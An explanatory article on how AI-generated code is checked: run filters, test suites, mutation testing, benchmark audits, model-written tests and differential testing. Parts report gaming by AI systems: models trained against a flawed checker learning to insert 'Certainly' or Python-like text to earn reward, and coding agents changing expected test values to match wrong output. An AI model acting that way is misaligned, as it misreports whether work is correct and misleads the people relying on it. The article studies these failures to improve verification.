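| *SQL-RewriteBench*: GPT-5.5 | 98.9% ran | 95.0% | 3.9% | Same result as the original query |
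| *Text2Vis*: charts by GPT-4o | 87% ran | 40% | At least 54% | Answer matched the expected one |
| Lagonsin: security tasks, four models | 83–95% worked | 24–36% | 57–76% | Worked and avoided the targeted flaw |

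## Training models on code that passed a filter

Developers train new models on code that older models wrote, so a wrong program that passes a filter can become a training example for the next model. If the training data pairs the faulty median function with the instruction "return the median", a model may learn the same mistake. Experimental results differ on how much this matters, partly because some teams only run the code and others also apply tests.

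### Running the code without testing it

*PrivCode++* runs the generated programs it uses for training but applies no tests to them. It is designed to train a model on private code without leaking that code. A small model, trained in a way that limits how much it can memorise, generated 50,000 programs, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote an instruction for each. Running the programs removed 17,190 of them (34.38%). Llama then described each remaining program, and the filter dropped another 2,955 (5.91% of the original 50,000) whose descriptions didn't match their instructions.

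The description check is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction came from the code. If Llama first describes the faulty median function as "returns the median of a list", it will probably do so again during the check. The function then enters the training data with an instruction it doesn't meet. If Llama instead describes the function as returning the upper middle value, the same code becomes a correct example.

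The percentages also depend on the order of the checks. In a comparison method that generated code without any guidance, running the programs removed 93.63% of the total and the description check removed 2.19%. But only 3,183 programs reached the description check, and it rejected about a third of them. In *PrivCode++* itself, the description check rejected 9% of the programs that ran.

### Passing solutions against failing ones

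Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeInstruct*, measured what tests add. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote solutions to 5 million Python exercises, ten tests for each solution, and a quality rating out of 5. The team then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on four different selections of 500,000 samples. The benchmarks marked "+" use many more tests:

| Training samples | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
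|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.9 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 70.1 |
| Failed all generated tests | 80.0 | 75.3 | 80.1 | 69.8 |
| Passed all generated tests | 83.1 | 78.4 | 81.4 | 70.4 |
| Rated 5 out of 5 by the model | 84.8 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 71.4 |

Selecting solutions that passed was barely better than selecting at random. A gain of 0.2 points on HumanEval is less than one of its 164 exercises. Selecting by the model's own ratings gave the best results, but these were only 1.3 to 2.7 points above random selection.

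One weakness of these tests is that the same model wrote the solutions. If it miscalculates the median of [1,2,3,4] as 3, it may write a function that returns 3 and a test that expects 3. Ahmad and colleagues call this "self-consistency bias" and use it to explain why so many solutions passed every test. They attribute the small training gain instead to the filter, which reduces the variety of the training data by discarding the exercise along with the failed solution, and may discard some correct solutions. Shared authorship can't fully explain the small gain, because the same model also produced the ratings.

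Tests did worse still in *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a set of 736,712 Python solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for programming-contest problems. The released solutions had passed only a syntax check. To see whether tests would improve them, the team took 445,618 solutions to problems that already had test suites, ran up to 50 tests on each, and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three selections:

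| Training samples | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Failed all the tests | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

Training on failed solutions gave a LiveCodeBench score 5.3 points higher than training on the same number of passing solutions. On CodeContests, the difference was too small to support much of a conclusion. The full set gave the highest score on both benchmarks, but it was also three times as large.

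The team found that the failed solutions came from harder problems. Each sample also includes DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so a sample that ends in a wrong program may still contain useful steps towards solving a hard problem.

### Harder problems or better solutions

Separating these effects requires comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problems. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 41,000 samples and a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Training on the better solutions raised benchmark scores by 3 points, so correctness helps.

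The experiment compared extremes, though. The "correct" solutions passed 85% of their tests on average, and the "incorrect" ones passed 5%. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm a mostly correct program does, such as the faulty median function, which works on every list of odd length.

Gureja and colleagues also varied the number of generated tests that a solution had to pass. Requiring two tests instead of one raised scores by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered them again. The stricter filters had removed more of the hard problems. In a separate experiment, doubling the share of hard problems from 20% to 40%, with fewer easy ones, raised scores by 6 points, even though the filter accepted solutions that passed only 60% of their tests. This makes the *OpenCodeReasoning* result less surprising, since the benefit of harder problems could easily outweigh the harm from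 wrong solutions.

A failed test is also poor evidence that a solution is wrong if the test is bad. When junior programmers wrote new tests for a sample of Gureja and colleagues' data, 49% of the solutions that had failed the generated tests passed the new ones. If the failing group in *OpenCodeInstruct* contains many correct programs too, its scores understate the harm from incorrect ones.

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, found a modest benefit from filtering with established test suites. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to half of each benchmark and evaluated it on the other half. Keeping only solutions that passed raised the success rate of a single attempt by 1.1 points on HumanEval+, 2.0 on MBPP+ and 1.6 on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. The filter removed between a third and nearly three-quarters of the samples. This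 kind of training tends to lower single-attempt accuracy, so part of the gain may have come from the smaller set, which meant less training.

### Errors that the benchmarks miss

A model might also learn errors that its benchmark doesn't detect, such as a wrong median for even-length lists when the benchmark has only odd-length ones. Stricter benchmarks can reveal some of these errors. In *OpenCodeInstruct*, the model trained on failed solutions and the model trained on passing ones both scored 4.7 points lower on HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval. The extra tests therefore gave no sign that training on failed solutions had led to more hidden errors. However, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey with its own training comparisons, reports that scores fell less on the stricter versions of benchmarks when the training data already reflected feedback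 from running or testing code.

These benchmarks consist mostly of short exercises, so they would miss a learned habit such as returning an invoice without checking who is asking. The ablations in *OpenCodeInstruct* and *OpenCodeReasoning* also group crashes with wrong answers. They therefore can't show whether silent failures do more or less harm than the crashes that a compile-and-run filter removes.

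### When a false acceptance becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the result of a check directly controls what the model learns. The model writes several programs for a task, a test suite gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded programs more likely. GRPO, a common method, gives each program a weight of (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *r* is its reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that task. A positive weight makes a program more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

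Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the median task. Three are correct, two are the faulty median function, and three crash. The push depends on whether the tests include a list such as [1,2,3,4]:

| Program | With an even-length list | Only odd-length lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.29 | +0.77 |
| Faulty median function | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| Crashes | −0.77 | −1.29 |

When the tests use only odd-length lists, training promotes the faulty function as strongly as the correct one. A compile-and-run filter would give the same rewards, because the five programs that pass those tests are also the five that run. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes wrong verdicts as a particularly severe problem in code training, because test suites are incomplete and a task can have many correct solutions.

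A model can learn from a check that is often wrong if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain why in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. Let *f* be the probability that the check accepts a wrong program and *g* the probability that it rejects a correct one. If accepted programs receive a reward of 1 and rejected programs 0, a wrong program receives *f* on average and a correct one 1 − *g*, a difference of 1 − *f* − *g*. If both error rates are 20%, correct programs still receive 0.6 more on average, so the model should still learn to write correct programs, but more slowly.

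Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP while randomly reversing all the verdicts for a task. Reversing them 20% of the time left the final score within 1 point of normal training, although the margin of error allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

Real test suites make the same mistake every time. If no test uses an even-length list, the suite always accepts a median function that mishandles such lists, and that function earns the same reward as a correct one. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments leave out such persistent errors.

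In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted repeatable errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word and mostly still did the sum, but stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Rejecting correct answers mostly just delayed learning. A model trained against a check can therefore learn to pass it without doing the task.

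### Training against real test suites

The damage was much smaller in an experiment that used errors already present in a real test suite. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On new tasks, scored with the larger kind of suite, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and the statistical upper limit on the advantage of stricter tests was 0.75 points.

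Some of the extra reward went to bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that did so was one of these 2,821, so the model had no program that passed both sets to learn from.

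The share of falsely rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Training with weak tests seems to have left existing errors uncorrected rather than introduced new ones. Zhang repeated the main measurements with two other small models, but the main runs lasted only 400 steps. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

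In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues collected programs that passed some tests and failed others, and had a model write new tests to expose the errors. Training Qwen3-32B with these tests on about 3,300 contest problems gave a LiveCodeBench score of 68.39, compared with 65.41 for the dataset's original tests. Every method used about 40 tests per problem, so the gain didn't come from using more tests. Better tests may have made more difference here than in Zhang's experiment because the model was larger and the problems were harder.

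About 0.5 points of that gain came from giving partial credit to programs that passed only some of the tests. Zhang and colleagues added this because roughly 10% of the tests their validator accepted were still invalid, and a correct program that fails one bad test would otherwise get no credit.

Stricter tests can reject a lot of correct code. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), additional tests cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 20.28% to 3.00%, but they also cut the share of correct programs accepted from 100% to 80.52%. The researchers considered that loss acceptable because the problem was hard and the original tests had missed many of its subtleties. They also found generated tests that rejected correct programs for running too slowly or for mishandling inputs outside the specification. A model trained with those tests would lose rewards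 for programs that met the specification.

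## Test suites and what they miss

A test suite pairs a finite number of inputs with the outputs they should produce. It supplies the oracle that a compile-and-run filter lacks, but only for those inputs, so it is a partial specification. On every other input, a program that passes can do anything at all. Here is a small suite for the median task:

```python
assert median([7]) == 7
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
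assert median([5, 9, 1, 4, 8]) == 5
```

The faulty median function passes because all three lists have an odd length. A fourth line, `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5`, exposes the fault because the function returns 3.

A suite can also require things that the task doesn't. For example, a test that expects 0 for an empty list would reject Python's own `statistics.median`. Many real suites produce both false rejections from overly strict tests and false acceptances from low coverage.

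### Mutation testing

Testers can look for gaps in a suite by breaking the program on purpose. Mutation testing makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. If a test fails on a changed copy (a mutant), the suite has "killed" it. If every test passes, the mutant survives. Here are five mutants of the faulty median function, tested on the three odd-length lists:

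| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove `sorted` | Killed, because [3,1,2] gives 1 |
| Replace `len(xs)//2` with `len(xs)//3` | Killed, because the five-item list gives 4 |
| Replace `len(xs)//2` with `(len(xs)-1)//2` | Survives |
| Sort from largest to smallest | Survives |
| Replace `len(xs)//2` with `int(len(xs)/2)` | Survives |

On a list of five items, `len(xs)//2` and `(len(xs)-1)//2` both give position 2. On a list of four, they give positions 2 and 1, so for [1,2,3,4] the original returns 3 and the mutant returns 2. Both programs pass the suite because it has no even-length lists, which shows that the suite is weak. A tester who notices this has a reason to add a list such as [1,2,3,4], and working out its median, 2.5, reveals that both programs are wrong.

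The version with `int(len(xs)/2)` survives because it picks the same position as the original for any list that fits in memory. No test can kill an equivalent mutant like this, so testers exclude it from the mutation score, which is the share of the remaining mutants that the suite kills. Here the suite kills two of the remaining four. Testers need judgement to identify equivalent mutants, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way.

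Mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978, relies on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write code that is nearly right, so small changes to a program resemble real mistakes. The coupling effect is that tests that catch small mistakes also catch most of the larger mistakes that combine them.

The first assumption is doubtful for language models, which sometimes write a good solution to a different, better-known problem. The coupling effect may still help, since a suite that catches small slips will often catch a program written for the wrong task. But mutation changes only existing code, so if the median task also required skipping missing values and the function didn't do so, no small change to its single line would reveal the omission.

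### Measuring a suite against known programs

A more direct way to judge a suite is to run it on programs already known to be right or wrong. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of 456 problems from major programming contests, uses two rates:

- **True positive rate:** the number of correct programs that pass, divided by the number of correct programs.
- **True negative rate:** the number of wrong programs that fail, divided by the number of wrong programs.

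False rejections lower the true positive rate, and false acceptances lower the true negative rate. Neither rate means much alone, because a suite can get a perfect true positive rate by accepting every program or a perfect true negative rate by rejecting every program.

Early work concentrated on false positives, wrong programs marked as correct. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) altered existing test inputs to make new ones for its CodeContests dataset, and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output. This and other filtering cut the estimated false positive rate from 62% to 4%. In 2023, EvalPlus applied a similar idea to HumanEval and MBPP, recombining existing inputs according to their types. Researchers now use the enlarged versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval.

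Randomly changing a test input can break the problem's rules. For example, a task may ask for an order in which to complete jobs when some must come before others. If a random change makes two jobs each wait for the other, no valid order exists. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% had valid inputs. Agreement among 30 correct solutions can't rule out invalid inputs, because the solutions may all give the same meaningless output for one.

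The team then ran both datasets' tests on 1.72 million contest submissions with known verdicts. On more than 4,000 of about 10,000 problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. These submissions failed because of invalid inputs and because CodeContests compared each output with a single stored answer, though many problems have several correct ones.

For *CodeContests+*, one language model agent writes a program that generates test inputs, and another writes a program that checks those inputs against the problem's rules. A third writes a checker for problems with several right answers. The new dataset used about 25 tests per problem instead of 101, and had over 80% more problems on which both rates were high. The agents can still overlook a rule, but professionals make mistakes too. A problem in the 2007 world finals of the main university contest had an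 invalid test.

*AetherCode* reports 100% on both rates. Its team collected more than 30,000 human solutions, including at least 20 wrong ones per problem, and recruited 67 experienced contestants to write tests that would catch any wrong solution still passing. Because the team scored the tests on the same solutions they were written to catch, the perfect score is weaker evidence than a score on new solutions would be. Even if a suite rejected 20 new wrong solutions out of 20, that would show with 95% confidence only that it accepts fewer than about 14% of wrong programs. The team partly addressed this by having contest gold medallists review every suite. Models may also make mistakes that human contestants don't.

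### Tests aimed at a particular program

Some programming contests let contestants "hack" a rival's program by finding a valid input that breaks it. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, automated this. Their agent reads a program, tries small inputs to test its suspicions, and writes code that generates an input to expose the flaw. A trusted solution supplies the right answer, so the agent doesn't have to work it out. These are the rates for 1,000 contest problems:

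| Tests | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 98.96% | 76.33% |
| CodeContests+ | 96.02% | 85.72% |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's tests | 95.86% | 96.31% |

CodeContests accepts correct programs much more often here than in the earlier comparison, mainly because Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs first and these problems need no special checker. On another 1,000 problems that do need one, removing invalid inputs slightly lowered the true negative rate of CodeContests+, from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few wrong programs had been failing only on those inputs.

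Shi and colleagues treat a moderately lower true positive rate as a sign of a better benchmark, arguing that the new tests expose hidden bugs in programs labeled "correct". That may explain the small drop here, since experts checked 600 of the new tests and found them all valid. But a drop is not a reliable sign of a better benchmark in general, because it can just as well mean that the tests are wrong.

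A pass is more reliable when the test suite has a higher true negative rate, the share of wrong programs it rejects. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct and a suite accepts 96% of those. With a true negative rate of 85%, it also accepts 6 of the 40 wrong programs, so 9.4% of the programs it accepts are wrong. Raising the true negative rate to 96% lowers that share to 2.7%.

CodeHacker still misses many errors. In a trial on wrong programs that had passed the dataset's tests, it exposed 64.83% of them with the best model, DeepSeek V3.2. It missed more than a third even though it could read the code and was looking for a flaw.

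### What stricter tests cost

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (July 2026) used a model to write input generators for contest problems and took the expected outputs from human solutions that agreed with each other. In a random sample of 300 problems, 257 received new tests. On those 257, the mean share of wrong solutions accepted fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the mean share of correct solutions accepted also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%.

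Individual problems differed widely from both averages. The original tests accepted at most 0.60% of wrong solutions on half the problems, but more than 5% on 81 problems, which the new tests reduced to 27. On one problem, the new tests cut the share of wrong solutions accepted from 53.45% to 5.03% without rejecting any correct ones. On another, they cut it from 40.62% to 3.12% but also rejected three-quarters of the correct solutions.

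When a supposedly correct solution fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the solution may contain a bug that the old tests missed, or the problem may have several right answers. If the same few solutions fail several different tests, those solutions are probably wrong. If a large share of the supposedly correct solutions fail one test, the test is more likely to be at fault.

Filtering then removed tests that too many correct solutions failed. It also removed whole problems if more than a quarter of the correct solutions still failed or more than 5% of the wrong ones still passed. This gives more reliable verdicts, but it can leave mostly easy problems whose original tests were already adequate.

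### Tests borrowed from real projects

Programmers who fix a bug often add tests for it. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, reuses such tests from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs the tests that came with the human fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged to be fair.

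Each project's developers wrote the tests used in SWE-bench to check their own fix, not to judge every other possible fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches from three agents that had passed the benchmark. The benchmark had run only the test files that the human fix changed. When they ran all of each project's test files, they found that 7.8% of the passing patches broke something else.

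PatchDiff searches for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the human one. It finds functions that lead to the changed code, gives a language model both patches, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times per patch, which removes most tests whose results vary by chance. PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches.

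One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With a certain option switched off, creating an ordinary point failed with an error that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the option was off. Ordinary points then worked, but the library also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject. The tests didn't catch this because they covered only ordinary points.

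A patch can differ from the human patch and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 differing patches and found that 22 were certainly wrong, 4 were correct, and 51 could have been either. In one uncertain case, a user couldn't save a Matplotlib figure to a file. The agent's patch fixed that but left part of the figure empty on reloading, while the human patch kept that part available. The issue didn't specify which behavior was right, so any test that accepted only one would add to the specification.

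Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about 6 points. They counted none of the uncertain patches as wrong, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

### Mutating the patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) uses mutation testing to strengthen the same benchmark. GPT-5 first writes extra tests for each task, including tests for relevant lines that the existing tests never run. It then writes plausible mutants of the human patch that pass the original tests but are meant to contain a subtle error. Three models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the human patch. GPT-5 then adds a test to reject any wrong mutant that passes the enlarged suite, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent one.

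Yu and colleagues ran the new suites on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents. The suites rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

Mutation produced most of the later stages' benefit. GPT-5's first tests rejected at least one passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests for unexecuted lines raised that number only to 198, but mutation raised it to 251. That fits Goodenough and Gerhart's point that running every statement is usually not enough.

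The 19.78% probably includes some acceptable patches. The researchers inspected the new tests, found that those for 53 tasks required details specific to the human patch, and corrected them. Without those tasks, the suites would still have rejected 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total. But Yu and colleagues call every rejected patch semantically incorrect, which is hard to reconcile with the PatchDiff study, where 51 of 77 cases were uncertain.

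Yu and colleagues' main example is debatable. The Django web framework needed to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human patch converts the password to text first, and 25 agent patches didn't. These patches passed the original test, which used a text password, but failed a new test with a numeric one. Failing them is fair only if Django is supposed to accept numeric passwords, which isn't mentioned in Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue. Maintainers may still object to patches that pass, for reasons that tests rarely measure, such as poor readability.

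### An audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be a harder and more realistic successor, and OpenAI had recommended it. In 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit of its 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

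The problems fell into four main groups:

- Overly strict tests required implementation details that the task didn't mention, so they rejected working solutions.
- Underspecified descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced.
- Low-coverage tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.
- Misleading descriptions pointed the agent towards behaviour that the tests didn't want.

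The reviewers differed most on low coverage. It was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the audit could have missed broken ones.

The best models' pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests let through, and others may be good guesses at unstated requirements. Either way, the score reflects more than the ability to do what the task asks.

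Harder tasks don't come with better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-ABS lowered agents' scores by 16.46 points on average, slightly more than the 14.56 points on the easier benchmark.

### Tests that the model writes

When nobody supplies tests, the model can write its own. CycleGen did this as part of a method that raised the share of correct programs from 74.63% to 83.31%. However, a model can get the expected outputs in its tests wrong.

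Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, measured how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play two roles. The Auditor reads a program and proposes an input and expected output that should expose a bug, and the Fixer repairs the program. The researchers compared the Auditor's tests with trusted solutions on two sets of contest problems:

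| | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests they could check | 1,039 | 541 |
| Expected output was right | 75.6% | 70.8% |
| Exposed a bug, as a share of tests with the right output | 17.1% | 45.2% |

On APPS, 134 tests exposed a bug and 254 had a wrong expected output. A program that fails one of these tests may therefore be correct, so Tang and colleagues trained the Fixer to treat a failed test as a hint, without requiring the test to pass. When they did require the test to pass, the average share of problems solved across four benchmarks fell from 34.66% to 31.07%.

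Reading the program helped the Auditor choose test inputs. In one task, a program had to find how far street lamps must shine to light a whole street. The faulty program checked the gaps between lamps and the far end of the street, but not the near end. Placing every lamp near the far end exposes the error, and a tester who had read the code would know to try that. When the Auditor saw only the problem description, the share of problems solved fell to 30.04%.

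### Agents that approve their own mistakes

A model that writes correct programs doesn't necessarily write good tests. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and stretch by dividing them into small pieces. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often in a single attempt (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones that the researchers had prepared. GPT-6 Astra did best on this measure, with 82.6%.

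Six other models worked as agents that could run and revise their code. One of the two agent systems, SimpleAgent, used a version of the run check as its gate: an agent could submit only if its latest execution had ended with exit status zero. Across both systems, 249 completed submissions turned out to be wrong. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the agents' failures to notice into six overlapping categories:

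| Category | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 73.1% | The agent tested only a perfect cube, and the program failed on distorted shapes. |
| Generic consistency checks | 70.3% | The agent took the symmetry of a matrix as evidence that the calculation was right. |
| Non-independent verification | 28.5% | The program and its tests used the same wrong reading of a material property. |
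| Test accommodation | 12.0% | The agent changed a test to match the program's wrong output. |
| Changes after testing | 6.0% | The agent edited code that had passed and submitted it without running the tests again. |
| Ineffective assertions | 4.4% | The permitted error was larger than the expected answer, so an output of zero passed. |

In the example of test accommodation, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, worked on a task about how metal hardens as it deforms. One of its tests contained the correct expected stress, but its program gave a different value. Kimi K3 replaced the expected stress with a calculation that matched the program's output, without changing the program. Its tests then passed, but the program failed three of the benchmark's five checks. The equivalent for the median function would be to change the test's expected value for [1,2,3,4] from the correct 2.5 to 3 because the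 function returned 3.

Changing a test is sometimes right, since roughly a quarter of the Auditor's expected outputs were wrong. When a program fails a test and the same agent wrote both, the agent needs other evidence, such as the specification or a hand calculation, to decide which to correct.

The percentages are tentative because language models sorted the cases. The three judges chose identical labels for only 104 of the 249 cases, and another model decided the rest. The researchers also looked only at failures. Agents that submitted correct programs may have tested them just as narrowly, so the table can't show how much each habit raises the risk of error.

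### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues also tried splitting coding and testing between two models. The coder writes the program, and the tester works from the task description, runs a compiled copy without seeing the source code, and decides when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance of three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%. Working alone in a single pass, without running any code, Astra scored 68.8% on this measure and Fable 79.4%.

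It isn't clear how much of the gain came from separating the roles, because the researchers didn't test either model as a single agent that could run and revise its own code. That ability alone might explain some of the gain. Across both ways of assigning the roles, the tester also missed errors in 16 of the 170 programs it approved (9.4%).

One run with the roles reversed shows what a separate tester can add. Fable wrote a program to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms, and its first version matched a known solution for uniform stretching almost exactly. Astra tried other loads and shapes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. After a correction, 4 still failed. Astra then moved the material's whole boundary by the same amount, which should have moved every interior point equally, but one point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced the error to a wrong derivative, and the next version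 passed all 27 of Astra's accumulated tests and the benchmark's own checks.

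## Checks that need no known right answer

A test suite needs an expected output for every input, and someone has to work each one out. Other checks avoid this part of the oracle problem by looking for outputs that can't all be right. They compare different programs on the same input, or the same program on related inputs.

### When two programs disagree

Differential testing runs two programs meant to do the same thing on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Kaizen compared each translation with the original program, which it took as the reference. The method also works with two generated programs, neither of which has to be trusted. Suppose a model writes a median function twice, and only the second version averages the two middle values. On [1,2,3,4], the first returns 3 and the second returns 2.5. Because the task has only one right answer for that list, a tester who doesn't know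 the median can still tell that at least one program is wrong.

If a task has several right answers, a difference between two programs' outputs doesn't prove that either is wrong. Two programs that put jobs in a workable order can return different orders and both be correct. Rounding can also make two correct programs differ in the last decimal place. If the request is vague, each program may follow a reasonable reading of it. For "the middle value" of [1,2,3,4], one program might return 2 and another 3, but the user at least learns from the difference that the request needs clarifying.

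The disagreement rate also gives a minimum for the error rate. Draw an input at random, let *d* be the probability that the two outputs differ, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the probabilities that each program is wrong. Whenever the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, so:

*d* ≤ P(first wrong or second wrong) ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂

The last step holds because the sum counts twice any input on which both programs are wrong. Dividing by two shows that the average error, (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2, is at least *d*/2. If two programs disagree on 20% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 10%. This bound holds whether or not the programs fail independently.

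In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) prove the same inequality for programs sampled from one model. They call the disagreement rate "incoherence" and show that it is at most twice the model's error rate on the task.

Low disagreement doesn't put any upper limit on the error. Suppose a model sometimes writes the faulty median function and otherwise a correct one, and half the test lists have an even length and two different middle values:

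| Share of programs that are faulty | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Minimum error it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 21% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

As the faulty function becomes more common, the programs agree more, although their answers get worse.

### How many errors disagreement finds

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and 426 hand-checked tasks from MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task. For each of about 1,000 generated inputs, the researchers picked two of the ten programs at random and compared their outputs. They used the benchmarks' reference programs only afterwards, to measure how often the outputs were wrong.

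The programs disagreed at least once on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made some error. Valentin and colleagues counted tasks, though they describe the result as identifying about two-thirds of incorrect programs. A single disagreement counts the whole task as detected and doesn't show which of the ten programs are wrong.

Agreement was some evidence of correctness. On MBPP, the average error rate was 30% over all tasks and still 19% on tasks where the programs never disagreed. On HumanEval, the corresponding rates were 10.5% and 4.7%. The researchers acknowledge that some of these errors may come from ambiguous descriptions or faulty reference programs.

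With GPT-4o on MBPP, generating two programs per task detected 40% of the tasks with errors and cost about $2. Ten programs per task detected 72% for about $9, and fifty detected 81% for about $44. Making the model's choices more random raised detection from 54% at a low setting to 81% at a high one. Increasing the inputs from 100 to 10,000 added only about six percentage points, because more inputs can't distinguish programs that share an error.

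Ranking the 16 models by disagreement also gave nearly the same order as ranking them with the reference programs, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). Valentin and colleagues conclude that measuring disagreement can reliably replace evaluation with reference programs. That seems too strong, because a model that always wrote the same wrong program would get a perfect score.

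### Why programs fail together

Engineers hoped to use agreement between programs as a check long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If three versions each fail on 1% of inputs, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000.

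Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the programs as extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

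Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers didn't copy each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each programmer gets those wrong half the time but gets the rest wrong only once in 1,000. Each program then fails on about 0.6% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0036% of inputs, but they do so on 0.25%, about 70 times as many. In general, if *q* is the chance that a program fails on a given input, the chance that two fail together is the average of *q*², which equals the square of the average of *q* plus its variance. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument formally in 1985.

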